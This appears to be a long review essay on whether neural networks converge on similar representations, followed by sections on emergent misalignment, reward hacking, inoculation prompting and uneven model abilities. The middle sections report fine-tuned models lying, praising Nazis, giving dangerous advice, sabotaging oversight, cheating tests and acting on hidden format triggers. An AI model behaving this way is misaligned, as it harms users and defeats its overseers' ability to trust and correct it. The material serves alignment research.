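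The number of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the highest score that arises by chance will usually be higher for the deeper networks.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recalculated the highest score each time. They then found a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated networks would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

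$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

Across 204 pairs of image networks and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched the image networks more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore found little evidence that the overall patterns converge, though this doesn't show that they don't.

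*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To get a measure that is global but ignores distances, the paper uses the shortest set of links that connects all the items, like the least cable needed to connect several villages.

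In the five-item example, the image network might link cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to sledge, and sledge to bus. The language model might make the same links, except that it connects sledge to dog instead of wolf. They share three of four links, so the score is 0.75. You and colleagues found more agreement than expected by chance in all of the same 204 pairs of real networks, and generally more between larger models. They concluded that networks converge on relations between items beyond local neighbourhoods.

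This is good evidence that distance matters more than scale, but weaker evidence of global agreement. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always in the set of shortest links, so the new measure partly repeats the old one. Across the 204 pairs, the two measures ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depended on how well the two networks agreed about its length:

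$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_f-\log D_g|}{t}\right)$$

$D_f$ and $D_g$ are the lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when $t$ is 1, 0.39 when $t$ is 0.1, and almost nothing when $t$ is 0.01. When $t$ was 0.01, less than 6% of the original agreement remained on either measure. A stricter test always lowers the scores, so the fall alone proves little. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is stronger evidence and suggests that networks do not converge on exact distances as they grow.

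### Similar before an answer and different after it

The shuffling test can rule out chance, but not similarity that comes from the architecture. If two prompts are nearly identical, even untrained networks may represent them similarly. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this while comparing language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and also shared more neighbours. Training had made these models less alike, at least by these measures.

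It is risky to treat a high similarity score between two language models as evidence that they have learned the same thing, because even untrained networks could score as similar by passing along the words they were both given. Comparisons between images and text are less vulnerable to this problem, because a photograph and its caption have no pixels or words in common.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models stay similar as they compute an answer. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's activity. In each model, they looked for the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Similarity fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

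Usama and Chang interpret this as a sign that the models represent the question similarly, then reach an answer in different ways. CKA inflates scores for wide networks, but a language model's layers usually all have the same width, so width alone can't easily explain the drop. How the models divide text might, however. The last layers prepare the next piece of text, and different families of models divide text into different pieces, so these layers could differ even if the reasoning did not. They also report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in general, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The size of the drop probably depends on how they divided the layers.

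The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic but many ways to answer a question about science or common sense. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it separately, but it fits Sutton's remark about problems with only one solution.

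A probe that detected correct answers in one model was 66% accurate on others, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always choosing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the information the probe had used, the models changed only 1.5% of their answers on a few easy problems and 5.5% on a larger set. Finding the same information in two networks does not show that either relies on it.

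The table lists what these measures can establish.

| Measure | What a high score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | The networks group the same items together | Distances, and how each network arrives at the groups |
| CKA | The overall patterns of similarity match | Whether size or architecture caused the match |
| Shared links in the shortest set | The same links connect the items | Distances, and relations outside the set |
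| Joining two networks | One network can use the other's early layers | Whether their later layers work alike |
| A probe moved between networks | The same information is readable in both | Whether either network uses it |

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks whose outputs match but whose insides are very different. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made new pictures by slightly changing the networks that had drawn the parents, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture. Over many rounds of choosing what they liked, they bred butterflies, apples and a skull.

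Each Picbreeder network draws a single picture. It takes the position of a point, given by $x$, $y$ and the distance from the centre $d=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and outputs the colour of that point. Running it on every point produces the picture. A researcher can also draw a picture for any neuron by colouring each point according to how active the neuron is there. These pictures show everything that every neuron does, which is impossible with a language model.

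Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then started a second network with the same architecture from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to output the right colour at every point, which produced a skull that looks the same as the first.

The bred network and the trained network match only in their final output, a picture of a skull. The bred network's neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures. Most of these are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons produce irregular patchworks with many fine details that do not resemble a skull.

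An even simpler face shows how this can happen. Suppose that a picture has one row of points and two bright eyes, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Let $h$ be a function that equals 1 when its input is 1 and equals 0 otherwise. Two networks could draw the eyes as

$$b(x)=w\,h(x^2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b(x)=w_1\,h(-x)+w_2\,h(x)$$

When all the weights are 1, the pictures are identical. Raising $w$ to 2 brightens both eyes in the first picture, but raising $w_1$ to 2 brightens only the left eye in the second.

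Kumar and colleagues examined the skull networks in a similar way, using what they call *weight sweeps*, in which they changed one weight gradually and redrew the picture each time. One weight in the bred network controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull appear to wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. The published pictures show selected weights, but the researchers tried to choose representative ones and released the full set.

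A representation is *fractured* if it splits one idea, such as a skull's symmetry, into disconnected pieces. It is *entangled* if features that should be independent affect one another, as when changing an eye also distorts the jaw. Ideally, a network would learn each regularity once and be able to change each feature separately.

The trained network saw the correct colour of every point, so a repair test would have no missing data to supply. Kumar and colleagues think that the order of learning made the difference. Over the bred network's ancestry, the picture became symmetrical, then looked like a face, then became a skull. Each step could build on the last, while gradient descent trained the other network directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model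 might learn separate arithmetic tricks for calculus before it learns a general method, whereas a child learns arithmetic first.

### How far can the skull example stretch?

The main comparison uses one picture, but Kumar and colleagues find the same contrast in two others they analyse in depth. All three come from a collection of unusually successful pictures, so they may reflect breeding's best results rather than its typical ones.

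The networks are also tiny, and each learned a single picture. Huh and colleagues expect convergence among networks that do many tasks, so the skull network does not contradict them. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn once that skulls are symmetrical, because that would be more efficient. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, but warn that more examples could simply produce a network with more patches and better scores.

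People helped breed the network by choosing among pictures. They tend to like symmetrical ones, so their choices may have favoured order in a way that gradient descent did not. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the Picbreeder algorithm to evolve networks towards fixed target pictures, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may itself produce untidy solutions, even without gradient descent.

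Looking at one neuron at a time might make the trained network seem more disordered than it is, because a network could encode symmetry neatly across a combination of neurons even if no single neuron showed it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still broke up, while the bred skull still changed in recognisable ways.

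The evidence from language models is more mixed. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It seems to have used different methods for the same sum. GPT-4 got both right, but nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it had learned one general method or a better set of special ones.

One group trained a model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had learned to encode the position of the pieces, although it had never seen a board. Later work found that the model updated the position with a large collection of narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a player had just moved to a certain square and two particular squares nearby were occupied. A Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for adding a number near 40 to one near 50. Since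 the Othello model had a sensible picture of the board but updated it with a patchwork of rules, a network could group things as a human-like system does and still be fractured inside.

### Training a network to be orderly

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get more orderly networks from gradient descent without human breeders. Two members of the group had also worked on the skull study. They added a second network, which they call a *unified factored organiser*, and trained it to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Symmetrical or repetitive patterns are easier to reconstruct than irregular ones. The main network learns to reduce a combined loss,

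$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much order counts compared with success at the task. If the second network learned to reconstruct everything, it would stop favouring order, so Sheppard and colleagues update it using only the activity that it already reconstructs best.

With this method, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular neuron pictures. Judging the pictures by eye is subjective, so the group also tested the method on division in an arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again from 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1.

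Networks often learn such problems in two stages. In one run without an organiser, the network answered nearly all of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new problems stayed close to 0% for tens of thousands of steps. It generalised to them after about 79,000 steps. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. With an organiser, the typical network reached this point in about a twelfth as many steps. The saving in computation is smaller because both networks are learning, which makes each step require more computation.

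The ordinary network eventually generalised too, without any new examples, so further training can remove a disordered solution. The organiser's effect also suggests that the objective can steer gradient descent towards more orderly solutions. However, favouring patterns that compress easily could discard useful details, and nobody has yet shown that the method helps a large language model.

### Can a network use what it has learned?

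If two networks differ inside, they should respond differently when they have to learn something new. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this idea to test a network trained on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

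$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained the network further on examples of the forces between planets and their suns. It then predicted other forces poorly, although a network that already used Newton's law should have needed few examples to predict them. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they found expressions that did not resemble Newton's law and that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

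The network did not need Newton's law to predict orbits well. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise continue an ellipse without representing any force. As in the examples from learning theory, several solutions fit the training data. The missing law may still be a gap rather than a permanent difference. Training on a wider variety of physical problems might have made Newton's law the easiest way to solve them all, but the experiment did not test that.

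In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park trained networks on one or several kinds of geometric question about cities. Networks trained on a single kind arranged the cities internally in noticeably different ways. Training on several kinds made the arrangements more alike, even when two networks had no kind of question in common. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations.

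But the shared arrangement did not guarantee that a network could fit new cities into it. The network that could answer only distance questions about Atlantis had already learned all seven kinds of question. Park calls a kind of question a *divergent task* if training on it makes new cities harder to fit into the existing arrangement. The network's representation was already normal before Atlantis was added, so comparing it with a normal one at that point would not have revealed the problem.

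## What flawed rewards and narrow fine-tuning do to a model's goals and character

Training can also change what a capable model tends to do while leaving most of its skills intact. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026.

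They tested the models with open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

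Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models misbehave on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone could not explain the change.

Many other kinds of bad examples have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Even harmless examples can cause some misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this after training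 a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

Fine-tuning seems to do more than wear away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training may still contribute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers posted online. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some.

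### Rewards for bad answers

Flawed rewards can cause broad misalignment, as flawed examples can. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, even though a reward carries much less information about how to behave than a written answer does. Wang and colleagues infer that the model may already have had a representation of misaligned behaviour, which the reward strengthened. Models trained this way sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering, whereas the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

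Developers rarely reward bad advice on purpose, but they may reward a model for *reward hacking*, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For example, a program could pass a test by detecting it and printing the expected result. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but they deceived users more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

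In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in training that resembled the company's production methods. Models that learned to cheat on some tasks also became misaligned outside those tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model had to carry out tasks.

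### A bad character or an easy solution?

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of character would give the training answers. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. Training on such answers therefore gives more weight to malicious versions of the Assistant, and a malicious character also behaves badly on other subjects.

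Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the network's activity into 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad answers. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original model. The feature that most strongly caused misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

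Chen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method to find what they call *persona vectors*. They subtracted a model's average activity without a trait, $\bar h_-$, from its average activity with the trait, $\bar h_+$:

$$v=\bar h_+-\bar h_-,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding $\alpha v$, a scaled version of a trait's vector $v$, to the model's current activity $h$ strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and suppresses it if $\alpha$ is negative. The vector for "evil" combines features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The same vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training changes the model's character.

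*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the four models. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the selected features can cause misalignment, but it does not prove that fine-tuning works only through them.

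Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. They found stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account offers a natural explanation, because a cruel answer in the Assistant's own words is evidence about the Assistant's character, whereas a story about a tyrant describes someone else. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style mattered. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers written by people, which suggests that the text does not need to be machine-written.

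Another explanation is that general misbehaviour is easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both the bad behaviour and when to avoid it. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misbehaviour was much easier to learn, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is

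$$y=3g+nc$$

where $c$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight $g$ controls a general tendency to do harm, and $n$ controls a tendency limited to medicine. The factor of 3 means that pretraining has made the general tendency easy to strengthen. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad medical advice pushes $y$ towards 1. Gradient descent changes $g$ three times as fast as $n$ and stops at $g=0.3$ and $n=0.1$. The medical answers now match the training data, but answers on every other subject have a harmfulness of 0.9. The narrow solution, $g=0$ and $n=1$, would fit the same data perfectly but requires a larger change to the weights.

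Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by varying the learning rate in different ways while training a model on risky financial advice. No run clearly behaved better than others that had learned the training data equally well. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but they tried this on only one model and one dataset.

Both explanations can be true, since a ready-made villain character could be why the general tendency is easy to strengthen. But they lead to different predictions.

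| Test | If training selects a character | If training finds the easiest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Give the Assistant an innocent reason for its bad answers | Misalignment should spread less | Misalignment should spread less if the reason makes the answers easier to produce |
| Train a morally neutral habit, such as answering in Spanish | The habit need not reveal a good or bad character | The habit should spread in much the same way |
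| Ask about subjects far from the training data | A single bad character should misbehave there too | Misalignment may fade with distance |

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions from real chatbot users and measured how close the model's representation of each one was, before fine-tuning, to the average of the bad training examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and training set. Ordinary models instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harm, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than activate a general evil persona.

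The correlation makes distance look like a better guide to individual answers than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the questions into groups of up to 20 and compared group averages, which hides much of the variation within each group. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers showed the pattern too.

Their other experiments also count against the idea that training selects a single bad character. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such changes in format cut misalignment by about half across the models and datasets they tested. In one model trained on bad medical advice, they removed a direction in its activity that they had linked to misalignment, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from it the corresponding direction found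 in a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Marks and colleagues could reply that training selects several bad characters, each suited to a different setting. That version fits the evidence better but makes a model's behavior harder to predict.

### Almost the same examples with a different meaning

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction to produce them. Tan and colleagues placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then removed it when they tested the model. This almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow task of writing insecure code.

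Marks and colleagues compare training an assistant to write insecure code on request with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The praise encourages acting, whereas praise for real bullying would encourage bullying. Similarly, the assistant may simply be following instructions.

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would insert an unrequested security hole 50% of the time, and a decent one 1% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice rises to about 34%. If a teacher asks for the insecure code and both kinds of assistant would provide it 90% of the time, the same answer leaves the probability at 1%, because either kind is equally likely to give it.

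The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Small changes in wording also mattered, and instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil.

Inoculation also works on morally neutral habits. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers to math problems written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

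Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less need to change the model's general habits. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that an instruction alone raises the harmfulness of the medical answers to 0.8. If its effect stays fixed, training has to add only 0.2, which raises the harmfulness of answers on other subjects to 0.18 instead of 0.9. This explanation fits an earlier finding, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that instructions tend to work better when they draw out the unwanted behaviour more strongly. Many instructions draw it out only weakly, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

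The Spanish experiment supports an explanation based on surprise, because that explanation doesn't depend on good or bad character. But what surprises a model depends on what it has already learned. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. A similar instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

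The effect of an example depends on what it implies as well as what it contains, which makes flawed data harder to recognise. Someone who checked only the answers in Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code would find no difference, yet training on one set made models broadly misaligned, while the other appeared harmless.

### Repair by retraining

The misalignment at first seems easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead, unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%. Such a small repair would be surprising if the original training had replaced the model's whole character.

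On a broader set of tests, retraining did not return some kinds of misbehaviour to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may therefore stop bad behaviour from spreading without removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary tests would miss. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they told it to write its answers inside Python code, the rate rose about tenfold, but only to 0.41%.

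Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid far more misalignment. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o behaved well on the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to use the Python format. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

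The earlier calculation suggests why the order of training might matter. After training on bad medical advice, $g$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 0.1. Later training on good answers about other subjects lowers $g$ to 0 but does not change $n$, so the harmfulness of medical answers falls from 1 to 0.1. If the good and bad examples are mixed from the start, the only perfect fit is $g=0$ and $n=1$, so the model behaves well on other subjects but gives fully harmful medical answers. Real models are much more complicated, but the experiments show the same contrast.

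The classroom explanation for insecure code also gave only partial protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar explanation about preparing a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

Inoculation can create a trigger too. One training set contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. The personal questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When asked for its name in this format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models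 rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered the claim.

In Anthropic's production-style training, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better there partly because the models learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculating instruction was given again, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

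Whether a model passes the repair test therefore depends on where investigators look. Examining the inside of the network may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their behavioural test detected no misalignment. A lasting trigger is also weaker evidence of permanent change if the retraining never covered the setting that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues used ordinary conversation to repair a model trained on insecure code. A fuller experiment would also train the model on good answers in the Python format, then test it with other programming cues.

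### A different system or a familiar villain?

A misaligned model has different tendencies from the original, even when its abilities are much the same, but these new tendencies often come from its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Stories about dangerous AI often use this goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would have encouraged it. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

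These results support the data argument, since a model can learn the character of a villain or a fictional machine from human text, as well as that of a helpful assistant. On this reading, bad training need not create a new kind of mind.

The way these models switch between characters is harder to match to a human type. People behave differently at work and at home, and a dishonest accountant may be a kind parent. But we would not expect someone to start praising Nazis because they had to answer inside Python code. The system producing these characters may be unfamiliar even if each character is familiar. This fits the comparison between a language model and an author, although authors do not usually change a character's morals because the text is formatted differently.

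Reward training poses a separate problem because it might create a drive that didn't come from any character in the training text. Karpathy expects reinforcement learning to teach models to guess what a task is and collect its reward. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that agents involved in a real security incident seemed to be driven mainly by working out how they were scored. This makes Karpathy's idea more plausible, but people behave in similar ways. Students study marking schemes, and employees find ways to meet a target without doing the work it was supposed to measure.

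To explain Anthropic's results, MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that inoculation breaks a link, learned in pretraining, between cheating and other bad behaviour. If they are right, reward makes a model more likely to cheat, while its pretraining text influences whether it also becomes dishonest or malicious in other situations. Researchers could test this by pretraining one model on text that often connects cheating with other wrongdoing and another on text that rarely does, then rewarding both for the same cheating. If both became equally misaligned on unrelated tasks, the link in the text would probably not be the cause.

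## Whether the uneven abilities of current models are gaps or signs of a different kind

The abilities of current models are as hard to interpret as their characters. A model can solve a research problem in physics but not remember what its user said the day before, unless other software has saved the conversation. If these weaknesses are gaps, they should fill in as training broadens, and a model that improves at one kind of task should usually improve at others. If models are a different kind of intelligence, some weaknesses should survive broader training, shift to other tasks, or disappear one at a time as developers train for each.

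### Weak spots that disappeared

Some weaknesses that sceptics once cited have disappeared. In ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize foundation, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software.

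We would expect such jumps if the earlier models were incomplete, but also if developers had trained the later models on thousands of similar puzzles. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which other abilities improved.

### Do abilities rise together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common pattern in models' scores on many *benchmarks*, or standard tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used principal component analysis, which tries to summarise many scores with a few numbers. With one number per model, the summary has roughly the form

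$$s_{ij}\approx\mu_j+w_j\,g_i$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $\mu_j$ is the average score on that benchmark, $g_i$ is the model's general level, and $w_j$ is how much that level matters for the benchmark. This single number captured about half of the variance in the scores. The main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a higher general level tended to do better at science questions, coding and mathematics alike.

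In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories almost as well as it predicts its rank on others in the same category.

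Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, which Epoch AI notes differ on almost any task. Suppose that one model from 2024 scores 30 on coding and 40 on mathematics, while another scores 40 on coding and 30 on mathematics. Two models from 2026 each score 40 points higher on both subjects than one of the 2024 models. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, yet the correlation between coding and mathematics scores across all four models is 0.88.

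Even a real general factor need not be a single ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are. Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the correlations between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

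After Epoch AI removed the general factor, a weaker pattern remained, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to carry out tasks, but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the pattern was only borderline significant.

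Newer models still have uneven abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released a new version of its index in October, and six different models led at least one of its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. It scored only 37% on a difficult set of academic questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 58. The overall lead changes quickly, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a later score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

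### GPT-5 on a scale for people

Another approach is to measure models on abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based their scale on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. They divided intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a model that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100.

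| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, including several that began at zero, which supports the view that weak spots are gaps. But neither model could store new long-term memories, and both scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, a skill that Hendrycks and colleagues count as part of retrieving memories.

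Of current models' weaknesses, the zero score for storage is the most likely to remain however much training data is added, because a deployed model's weights no longer change. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights in response to experience. That would change the learner rather than its data, so by the repair test, current models lack more than data.

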